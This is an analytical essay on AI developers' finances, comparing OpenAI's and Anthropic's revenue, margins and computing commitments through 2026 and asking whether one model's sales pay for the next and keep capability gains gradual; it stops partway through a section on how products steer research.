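Recognised revenue is the sales a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue takes a recent period, often a month, and scales it up to a year. The two are equal when sales are flat, but the gap between them widens the faster sales grow. Suppose a company's sales have grown 10 percent a month and have just reached $1 billion a month. Its run-rate is $12 billion, but it booked about $7.5 billion over the past twelve months and will book about $23.5 billion over the next twelve if the growth continues. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it recognised $4.6 billion.

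Run-rate has no standard definition. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide for investors, companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes annualise recent bookings. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the results, according to Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Thirteen periods of 28 days cover 364 days, so the multiplication is fair, but the 28 days may be unusual. An earlier post by Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous account from Axios of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month because nobody had set usage limits on its Claude licences. If all of that spending fell inside the 28 days, it would have added $6.5 billion to a run-rate that Anthropic then put at $47 billion.

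OpenAI's method is less clear. The company declined to explain it to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of its customers' usage. The period used to project a yearly figure can be very short. In early December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that advertising had gone from $2 billion a year to $3 billion in less than a month. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the higher figure to sales on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the American year. OpenAI sold about $8 million of advertising that day and multiplied by 365.

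### The clouds' share and falling prices

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing expense. This is gross revenue, whereas net revenue would include only what Anthropic keeps.

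龙玥 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, drawing on Reuters, reported that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, or $351 million. Anthropic counts that money as revenue, and subtracting it would lower its 2025 total by about 8 percent. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that accounting rules call for gross figures because it sets the price and provides the service. Both can be right. At the same 8 percent, the difference for the first nine months of 2026 would be more than $2.5 billion.

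Even so, the dispute doesn't change which company sells more. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. If every Anthropic sale had gone through a cloud company that kept 16 percent, the ratio would still be about 1.4 after subtracting that share.

Falling prices are a bigger problem for anyone who uses revenue to judge what AI is worth. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80 percent, and that of the mid-priced Terra by 20 percent. Anthropic then scrapped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model, according to The Stack's *anthropic follows openai with frontier model price cuts*. After an 80 percent cut, a model has to process five times as much text to earn the same money. If customers use it only three times as much, its revenue falls by 40 percent even though they get three times the work out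 of it.

Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and resells access to AI models, has published figures for a milder case. In Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes cites Vercel's data for July 2026. The volume of text that customers processed rose 59 percent, the average price fell 13.6 percent, and spending rose 37 percent. Spending therefore grew less than two-thirds as much as use.

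Anthropic reported that price reductions on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and would have risen by about $6 billion without the lower prices.

So revenue is usually a lower bound on what customers gain from a product, except in accidents like the half-billion-dollar month or when companies pay for experiments that produce no result. A lower bound is enough to show that a partial advance has value. But funding for the next model depends on the money received, so for that purpose a price cut is a real loss.

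### OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020 and began charging them that October. In August 2021 it released Codex, a version trained on computer code, as a free trial. OpenAI published no revenue for those years, and press reports put its 2022 revenue at about $28 million. The year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Friar's January 2026 statement. The autumn 2026 figures come from the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, and the quarterly figure follows from the 1.7 ratio.

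| Date | What was new | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | First charges for GPT-3 | Unpublished | |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (30 November) | About $28 million | Whole year |
| End of 2023 | ChatGPT subscriptions (February), GPT-4 (March) | $2 billion | Run-rate |
| End of 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | $6 billion | Run-rate |
| End of 2025 | Codex coding agent (May), GPT-5 (August) | More than $20 billion | Run-rate |
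| Third quarter of 2026 | GPT-6 (September) | About $10 billion | Three months |
| End of September 2026 | | About $50 billion | Run-rate |
| End of November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (17 November) | About $50 billion | Run-rate |

The largest jump in revenue, roughly seventyfold, came between 2022 and the end of 2023. That figure is exaggerated because it compares revenue for all of 2022 with annualised revenue for the final month of 2023, but the jump would be very large on any measure. A better model was only part of the cause. ChatGPT launched on a close relative of models that developers could already pay to use, and OpenAI added a free chat window that anybody could use. OpenAI started selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023 and gave subscribers the much stronger GPT-4 in March, so the effects of the product and the model are hard to separate.

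OpenAI doesn't publish a full breakdown of its revenue by product. It announced on December 2, 2026, that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, about half of the run-rate, though OpenAI also sells cheaper and more expensive plans. Advertising, which it began testing in early 2026, makes up about 6 percent of the run-rate even at the Cyber Monday rate. The company told Forlini that its run-rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter but didn't give the amount.

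### Anthropic and Claude Code

Anthropic's figures are much better because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its annual revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The company added its third-quarter results on November 2, 2026, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). The filing and reports on it give enough half-year and quarterly totals to work out every quarter since the end of 2024. The run-rates are from Anthropic's announcements, except the last, which is an estimate by the investor research firm Sacra.

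| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.20 billion | | About $1 billion (year-end) |
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | 91% | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | Over $5 billion (August) |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | About $9 billion (year-end) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $14 billion (12 February) |
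| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $30 billion (6 April), $47 billion (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | Over $65 billion (July) |
| October 2026 | | | About $80 billion (month-end) |

The accounts support the run-rates. Four times second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May, and four times third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, a little above the July figure. The $30 billion claim in April, which sceptics doubted, fits the same growth curve.

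Investors were disappointed when Anthropic's growth fell to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A similar slowdown at the end of 2025 came just before the two fastest quarters in the series, so one slow quarter is weak evidence about the next. But the third quarter of 2026 was the first in which Anthropic added less quarterly revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Lower prices account for $600 million of the difference, which is less than half.

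Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts usage charges at 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21 percent. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and accounted for 74 percent of revenue, while roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts about 250 customers that spent more than $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the nine months. 龙玥, reporting on a confidential draft of the filing in September, wrote that most large customers had no long-term contract, so they could leave or cut their spending at any time.

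Claude Code, a coding agent, is the only product whose revenue Anthropic has announced several times. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025 and the full product in May. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $500 million by early September and reached $1 billion in November. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* put it at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18 percent of Anthropic's total. From September to February, it doubled about every ten weeks.

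Coding agents earn so much because one person can start a lot of paid work. A business on a metered plan pays for every step the agent takes, including retries. Huxiu, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that business users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5 percent of Claude Code users spent about twenty times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month each.

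### Whether better models bring in more money

Customers move to new models quickly. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), models that Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 earned over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. But we can't tell from this share how much revenue the new models added. If every customer had replaced an old Claude model with a new one and used it just as much at the same price, the new models would have earned nearly all the revenue without increasing the total. Flat revenue can still be a success, because a developer that stopped releasing models would probably lose customers to its rivals. To find out what a new model adds, we need to compare total spending with what it would have been without that model.

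Revenue also depends on how a company charges. Huxiu points out that a ChatGPT subscriber on the $20 plan who uses it more each month pays OpenAI nothing extra unless they upgrade, and may cost more to serve. A business that pays Anthropic by usage pays more as soon as the model becomes good enough to take on another task. The same improvement could therefore appear at once in Anthropic's revenue and hardly at all in OpenAI's, so steady subscription revenue is weak evidence that a model hasn't improved.

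OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when it released GPT-6. But GPT-6 came out in September, so it was on sale for at most the last month of the quarter, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent over the same period. Most of OpenAI's growth could have come from rising demand across the market.

Monthly revenue within the quarter suggests that GPT-6 did help. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up 50 percent from the second quarter, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or $2.2 billion a month. A run-rate of $50 billion at the end of September implies about $4.2 billion for that month, leaving an average of about $2.9 billion for July and August. Revenue was already growing before GPT-6, but September was more than 40 percent above the July–August average. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's run-rate may reflect only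 its best recent weeks, in which case September was weaker and July and August were stronger.

Price probably explains part of that success. Huxiu reports that the larger GPT-6 model, Astra, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a combined intelligence test by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, at 40 percent of the cost per task. A new model can therefore bring in a lot of revenue without being more capable than a competitor's existing model.

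### GPT-6.2 and the two flat months

Forlini reports that OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 at least in part, while Landymore writes that revenue was flat "largely because of" the new model. Early testers had disliked it. One of them, a developer, recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, though he praised how it operated a computer.

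The dates fit this explanation badly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, so it was on sale for only the last 14 of the 61 days. For the first 47 days, OpenAI was selling GPT-6, which customers liked.

OpenAI's plan makes it possible to estimate how much of the shortfall came before the release. Huxiu reports that in October the company expected a run-rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Growing steadily to $70 billion from $50 billion at the end of September would take about 12 percent a month, which would put the run-rate at about $62.5 billion by the end of November. The actual figure, $50 billion, was 20 percent below that, which matches the reported shortfall. If revenue stayed flat throughout, OpenAI was already more than $9 billion behind its plan on the day it released GPT-6.2, about three-quarters of the gap at the end of November.

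A successful launch could hardly have closed the gap in two weeks. If GPT-6.2 had raised OpenAI's daily revenue by 25 percent from its first day, November's total would have been only about 12 percent higher. Daily revenue would have had to rise immediately by more than half to bring the month's run-rate up to plan.

The press explanation could still be right in a weaker form. OpenAI may have planned on a new model in the fourth quarter to produce another rise like September's, which GPT-6.2 didn't produce. The Journal's sources gave only the two end points, so revenue may also have risen in October and fallen back once customers had tried GPT-6.2. Monthly figures would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

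Competition fits the dates better. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40 percent of Fable's price per unit of text. That removed most of the advantage that had made GPT-6 attractive. On October 13 Google released Gemini 4 Argon at one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, so customers in general were still increasing their spending on AI.

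Data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, supports this account. Opus 5.5 peaked at 33.4 percent of estimated spending there in its fourth week on sale. GPT-6 came out in September, and that week ended before GPT-6.2 appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9 percent in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the same age. The comparison makes GPT-6.2 look worse than it was, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 and customers may have seen little reason to switch. OpenRouter's users can also change models easily, so they react to competition faster than a company with a year's contract.

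GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This lack of improvement may matter as much as the timing of GPT-6.2's release. Businesses have shown the most willingness to increase their spending on coding, so a model can get better in other ways without earning more from coding.

Anyone who relies on OpenAI's recognised revenue may miss the stall. A constant run-rate of $50 billion brings in $12.5 billion over a quarter, 25 percent more than the $10 billion of the third quarter, so the fourth-quarter accounts could show healthy growth even if sales stayed level from October to December.

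### The 2021 predictions

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what Codex would earn as they tried to turn their disagreement into a bet on coding tools. Christiano expected its value to be modest relative to the research behind it. He thought revenue might quickly reach something less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that path reaches $320 million in 2026.

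Claude Code's annualized revenue alone was almost eight times that in February 2026. The forecast had probably failed much earlier. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that originally ran on Codex, went on general sale in 2022. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. By most accounts that means at least $200 million a year, while Christiano's path allowed $80 million for 2024. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex model in March 2023 and later reused the name for its coding agent, so the forecast makes sense only for coding tools as a group.

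Yudkowsky was much vaguer. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If he had to bet on a big jump in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as coding tools or AI companions. He also offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's specific path. He would have won that bet, but it was easy to win because it ruled out only one outcome.

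They then considered a fairer version, in which Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. Yudkowsky asked how they would measure that, and they never settled it. One way is to compare each quarter's growth with the average. No developer publishes a quarterly series for coding tools, so I use Anthropic's recognised revenue as a stand-in. From the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, it grew by an average of 89 percent a quarter. The fastest quarter, at 144 percent, had as much growth as about 1.4 quarters at the average rate, and the slowest had as much as about 0.6. On this measure, revenue was closer to Christiano's smooth curve than to a series of jumps.

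The measure has two weaknesses. Three-month totals smooth out sudden changes within a quarter, and Anthropic's run-rate more than doubled in the eight weeks between February 12 and April 6. The series also doesn't show how a product begins. Claude Code went from full release to a $500 million run-rate in about four months, although programmers could already buy other coding assistants, so some of its customers already knew the idea.

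Christiano was right that coding assistants would start out weak and improve through many versions, and right about the general shape of the revenue. He was wrong about the speed. He expected revenue to take a year to double, and Claude Code's doubled in weeks. Yudkowsky correctly identified an industry that would rise unusually fast. He also warned that competition could keep a developer's earnings well below the value of what it built, and the price cuts of 2026 and OpenAI's flat autumn revenue support that warning. Despite competition, Anthropic's revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year.

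Christiano, the best-known advocate of the smoothing argument, underestimated how valuable partial coding tools would be and how soon. That error favors his argument, but such fast growth is less helpful to anyone hoping for warning. Anthropic's revenue looks fairly smooth from one quarter to the next, but an observer who checked once a year would have seen it multiply by nine in 2024 and by twelve in 2025.

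## How to check whether one model pays for the next

Anthropic lost a lot of money in 2025 even as its sales soared. In the last quarter, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A developer's sales can therefore grow very fast while someone else pays for its next model. To test the funding link in the smoothing argument, we need to compare the money a developer has left after serving its customers with the cost of the next model.

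### Accounts by year and accounts by model

Ordinary company accounts compare everything a company earned in a calendar year with everything it spent, including research on a model that customers can't buy until the year after. Accounts by model compare what each model earns during its selling life with the cost of the research that produced it and the computing that runs it for customers, usually called serving. A model's selling life lasts from its release until a better model takes its customers.

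Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the difference in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of Stripe. He imagined a company that spends $100 million training a model, which brings in $200 million the following year. That same year, the company spends $1 billion training a successor, and so on, with each model costing ten times as much as the last and earning twice its cost.

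| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $0.1 billion | –$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | –$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

In the example, every model makes money, but the company loses more each year. As Dubach recounts the argument, the losses could end when scaling reaches physical or practical limits, training costs level off and the company collects the profits of its last generation. If the company stopped after the $10 billion model, it would take in $20 billion in year 4, more than covering the $8.9 billion it had lost. If that model were no better than the one before it, the company would not recover most of the $8.9 billion.

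Let m be a model's revenue and g its successor's training cost, both as multiples of the model's own training cost. The company's result for the year is that training cost times (m − g), so the company loses money whenever g is greater than m, even if each model is profitable. Sales cover a share m/g of the successor's cost. In Amodei's example this is 2/10, or 20 percent, so investors have to put up the other 80 percent for every new model. The example is a good answer to the charge that AI companies sell at a loss, but it is weak support for the claim that one model pays for the next.

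The example also overstates the developer's profit because Amodei left out the cost of serving the model. If serving takes half of the revenue, the $100 million model only breaks even. If it takes 70 percent, the developer keeps $60 million of the $200 million in revenue and never recovers the cost of training.

Developers also run many smaller experiments to find out what works before the final training run, the long computation that produces the model they sell. They don't publish how they divide their computing between the two. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took only a minority of this. If experiments cost four times as much as the final run, Amodei's $100 million model cost $500 million in total, far more than its $200 million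 of revenue. But much of what researchers learn from experiments also helps with later models, so charging one model for all of them overstates its cost.

How spending is split between experiments and the final training run also affects how easily a developer could skip a step. If the final run costs more, every larger model needs a large new investment. If the experiments cost more, a developer who learns their results cheaply, from publications or a rival's former staff, can build a comparable model for much less and needs less revenue to fund it.

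### GPT-5's four months

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate a real model's accounts. OpenAI doesn't publish costs or revenue for single models, so the paper counts everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI's monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by December. If revenue grew smoothly between those points, it totaled roughly $6 billion for the period.

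The estimated cost of serving was about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. That is a gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving) of around 30 percent, with a range of 25 to 45 percent. Staff who ran the products cost about $1 billion more, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. After those costs, but before any research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even. The estimate also excludes the share of revenue, about a fifth, that OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft, which would have taken another $1.2 billion.

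The research cost is harder to pin down. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, but there is no clean way to assign a share of that to GPT-5. They counted the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent in the four months between the April release of o3, GPT-5's predecessor, and GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 made $2 billion in gross profit in its four months on sale, or half a billion dollars a month, so repaying the research would have taken ten months. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short selling life to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the original GPT-5 within three months.

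The 30 percent margin is weaker evidence than it looks. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the year's serving cost from a reported margin of 33 percent for all of 2025, then assigned GPT-5 a share in proportion to its revenue. Their figure is therefore close to the company's average for the year, and can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper to serve than earlier models. They revised it in March 2026, when new information led them to raise their estimate of the serving cost.

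The cost of serving free users matters even more. It made up 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving costs, and a company could fairly call it marketing. Without it, GPT-5's gross margin would have been about 60 percent and its gross profit about $3.7 billion. That is still less than the $5 billion spent on research, but the shortfall is much smaller, and the conclusion that GPT-5 didn't repay its research could be wrong if a good part of the $5 billion went to other products or later models.

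If we charge each model for all the research done in the months before its launch, accounts by model are yearly accounts with a lag equal to the time between models. In Amodei's example, the lag is a year and costs rise tenfold in that time, so the two methods give opposite answers. With a new main model every four months, the lag is short and the two methods give nearly the same answer.

### The accounts for 2026

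Anthropic's filing lets us follow one company through this year. The figures below combine Sacra's nine-month totals with the half-year results in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Subtraction gives the first quarter and the column of other costs, which covers staff, marketing, the cloud companies' share of sales and everything else.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Other operating costs | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
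|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | –$1.7 billion | –13% |
| Q2 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Q3 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | –$0.6 billion | 15% |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $15.7 billion | –$1.3 billion | |

The adjusted margin leaves out shares given to staff and non-cash charitable donations. The donations included about $2 billion in the third quarter to match employees' gifts. The net loss over the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value along with the company. Accountants record that rise as a loss, but no cash leaves the company, so we can ignore the charge when checking whether one model pays for the next.

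Computing costs changed much more than anything else in the accounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the figure rose to 58 cents, mainly because the company bought about $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts. Nolan quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals.

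The computing line covers research as well as serving, so an outsider has to estimate the split. One way is to work out the cost of serving from the hardware. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the cost of an advanced AI chip, about $4.30 an hour. A model that uses a trillion of its stored numbers to process each token (a word or a piece of one) needs about two trillion simple operations per token. A chip that can do ten thousand trillion operations a second and is busy 60 percent of the time processes a million tokens in about five and a half minutes, at a cost of about 40 cents. Anthropic charged $5 to read a million tokens with its Opus 4.7 model.

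Most of that gap may be profit, but not all of it. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the model, producing text usually costs several times more than reading it, and many customers get discounts. The post also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin is above 70 percent. If the margin were exactly 70 percent on all sales, Anthropic would have spent about $10 billion on serving paying customers over the nine months, leaving almost $9 billion of computing for research, training and free users.

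We can apply a version of Epoch AI's test to Anthropic without knowing how its computing is split between research and serving customers. Most of its revenue comes from models released in the previous six months, so six months is a reasonable estimate of how long a model sells. From April to September 2026 it took in $28.5 billion. We subtract the $15.4 billion it paid for computing in that period, as if all of it had gone to serving customers, and the roughly $6.4 billion it paid for computing in the six months before, as if all of that had gone to research. About $6.7 billion is left to pay researchers and cover other costs. Both subtractions are too large, because some of the earlier computing served customers and some of the later computing went into models that weren't on sale yet. Unlike GPT-5, Anthropic's models of mid-2026 probably repaid the research behind them.

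OpenAI has published no accounts for 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It gave staff about $6 billion in shares that year, according to Sevilla and colleagues, so the loss probably used no more than $15 billion of cash. These figures are a poor guide to whether GPT-6 covered its costs, because they are a year old and OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since.

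### How much of the next model customers pay for

Money from customers and investors goes into the same bank account, so any split of costs between them depends on a rule about which costs sales cover first. For the smoothing argument, it makes sense to subtract serving costs and the other costs of running the business from revenue, and to count the remainder as the customers' contribution to research.

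In 2025, OpenAI had about $4.3 billion of revenue left after spending about $8.8 billion on serving its models. It spent $15 billion on research and about $10 billion on other costs. Customers therefore paid for between 0 and 29 percent of the research, depending on whether the $4.3 billion is counted toward research or other costs first. Investors and lenders paid for the rest.

Anthropic was in much the same position at first. Its revenue covered only 36 percent of its operating costs in the first half of 2025, but 96 percent over the first nine months of 2026, when the shortfall was $1.3 billion. If research took $9 billion of computing, customers paid for at least 86 percent of it. Counting the researchers' pay raises that share, because the research bill grows while the shortfall stays the same. In cash terms, customers paid for all of the research. Anthropic's operations brought in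 $6.6 billion more cash than they used, partly because it paid staff with shares.

Anthropic has hardly needed its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion. It raised $110.8 billion of the $141 billion in the first half of 2026, when it could already cover its cash costs. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash at the end of June.

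This makes Anthropic look more independent of outside capital than it is. It spent $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of the year because it rents nearly all its computing. Cloud companies buy the chips and other gear, which Tully puts at around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, and recover the cost through rent over several years. So Anthropic's customers paid the rent on the machines that trained its next model, but the money to buy those machines came from the cloud companies' shareholders and lenders. Tully adds that Anthropic has started to buy some of the chips itself, which will move part of this spending into its own accounts.

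The next generation will cost much more. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. Its other operating costs, excluding the donations, were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. The total is roughly $92 billion, compared with annualized revenue of about $80 billion at the end of October. If revenue stopped growing that month, customers would pay for about 87 percent of the coming year's costs, and Anthropic would have to find $12 billion elsewhere. To close the gap, revenue would have to average 15 percent above October's level over the year. Anthropic's revenue has grown by more than that in every quarter since the start of 2025.

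Later years depend much more on growth. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall before 2031, which works out at about $116 billion a year for computing alone after the first twelve months. The company had $13.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver at the end of September, so nearly all the revenue that would pay for this is not yet under contract.

### What investors' money does to the size of the steps

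The strict form of the funding link, in which sales of one model pay for the next, did not hold for OpenAI in 2025, and did not hold for Anthropic until the end of that year. It has held for Anthropic for about three quarters, but only because Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate few companies have ever matched. The loose form, in which investors fund the next model based on expected sales, has held throughout.

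That is enough to answer one objection to Christiano's 2018 argument. In his example, an early investor profits only if the weaker system earns money at a yearly rate above the full price of the stronger one. GPT-5 did not meet even the weaker condition of recovering its own research costs before its successor arrived. OpenAI built it anyway, and then built GPT-5.2 and GPT-6. An unprofitable step can happen if it persuades people that a later step will be profitable. Sevilla and colleagues make the same point about unprofitable models, which attract customers and help a lab raise money. They compare this to the ride-hailing company Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years of losses before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was almost two-thirds of that deficit.

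Investors who pay based on their expectations can keep the steps small. Anthropic's backers valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion that May. Each time, they could look at the latest model and its sales before deciding what to pay. A developer that has to raise money every few months needs something new to show each time, even if its products lose money.

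But outside money also makes larger steps possible. A company that can spend only what its customers pay can't let g rise above m. In Amodei's example, that would limit each new model to twice the cost of the last. The company would need more than three generations to multiply its training budget by ten, and would probably sell something at each stage. A company with investors to cover the difference can make the tenfold increase at once. It can skip the intermediate models that a sales-funded company would have had to build, though capability may not grow as much as the budget, since returns to training budgets usually diminish.

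A company with a large enough reserve can do without customers for a while. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic could have paid all its bills for about two years from the $132 billion it held at the end of September without selling anything. I see little reason to expect it to try, because its models sell for only a short time before rivals would take most of its customers, and its commitments depend on keeping them. GPT-5 didn't sell for long enough to repay its research, and the same short selling period pushes companies to keep releasing models. That pressure is much weaker for a company whose money comes from another business, or from backers who don't want products.

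### If revenue falls

A developer that depends on sales revenue has to cut research when sales fall, so its next model comes later or improves less, and the steps stay small. Anthropic's contracts don't allow this. Tully reports that 70 percent of the $630 billion in its seven largest computing deals is non-cancellable, while most of its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a threat to Anthropic's margins.

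If Anthropic's run-rate fell by a quarter, to $60 billion, and stayed there, the company would be short by about $32 billion in the first year and nearly $80 billion each year after that, on the figures above. Its September reserves would last a little over two years if it raised no new money. Meanwhile, it would still be paying for chips that customers no longer used, and the obvious use for them would be training models. A fall in revenue could therefore mean more computing for research for a year or two, and progress would slow only when cash ran low. A company in trouble might well put everything into one very strong model in the hope of winning its customers back.

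A company that still depends on investors has to worry about how a fall in revenue would change their expectations. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). That is nearly six times its operating loss for 2025, so a bad quarter or two wouldn't stop its research. The greater risk is to its next funding round. Investors value these companies on growth, so a year of flat revenue could hurt fundraising as much as a decline would hurt a company that funds itself through sales. Investors would probably also take one developer's trouble as a warning about the others, and several labs could lose their funding at the same time.

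Amodei is aware of this risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he thought models amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive within one or two years, but that trillions in revenue might take another one or two years, or conceivably five. He warned that building data centres too fast could be "ruinous" if forecasts were even slightly off. On that view, a company could predict the technology correctly and still go bankrupt because revenue came two years later than it expected.

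A general funding collapse would probably slow frontier progress for a time, but it might not make it smoother. Chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods, but nobody could afford to combine them in a large training run. The first developer to raise money again could use several years of improvements at once, so the models on sale before the collapse would be a poor guide to the next one, even if they had all been profitable.

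## How to tell whether selling products steers research toward small improvements

Selling products can fund a developer's next model, but it can also change what its researchers work on. If it pulls them toward small, dependable gains, products would keep capability steps small even when investors pay for most of the research. This effect is hard to observe because developers don't publish their project lists or say how they divide their computing power. Most of the evidence comes from leaked memos, departing researchers and the few companies that have chosen to sell nothing.

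### How customers could pull research toward small gains

Serving customers takes computing power that researchers also want. By the previous section's rough estimate, Anthropic spent about $10 billion on serving paying customers in the first nine months of 2026. Its researchers didn't lose that much computing power, because the customers' money paid for those chips and left a surplus that could buy more.

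Selling products competes with research for computing when companies can't buy more of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), all the frontier companies were short of processing power in March 2026, for both research and commercial work. Until new data centres open, each new customer leaves less computing for research. The total computing that researchers get is a better measure than their share of it, which can fall even while customers are paying for extra research.

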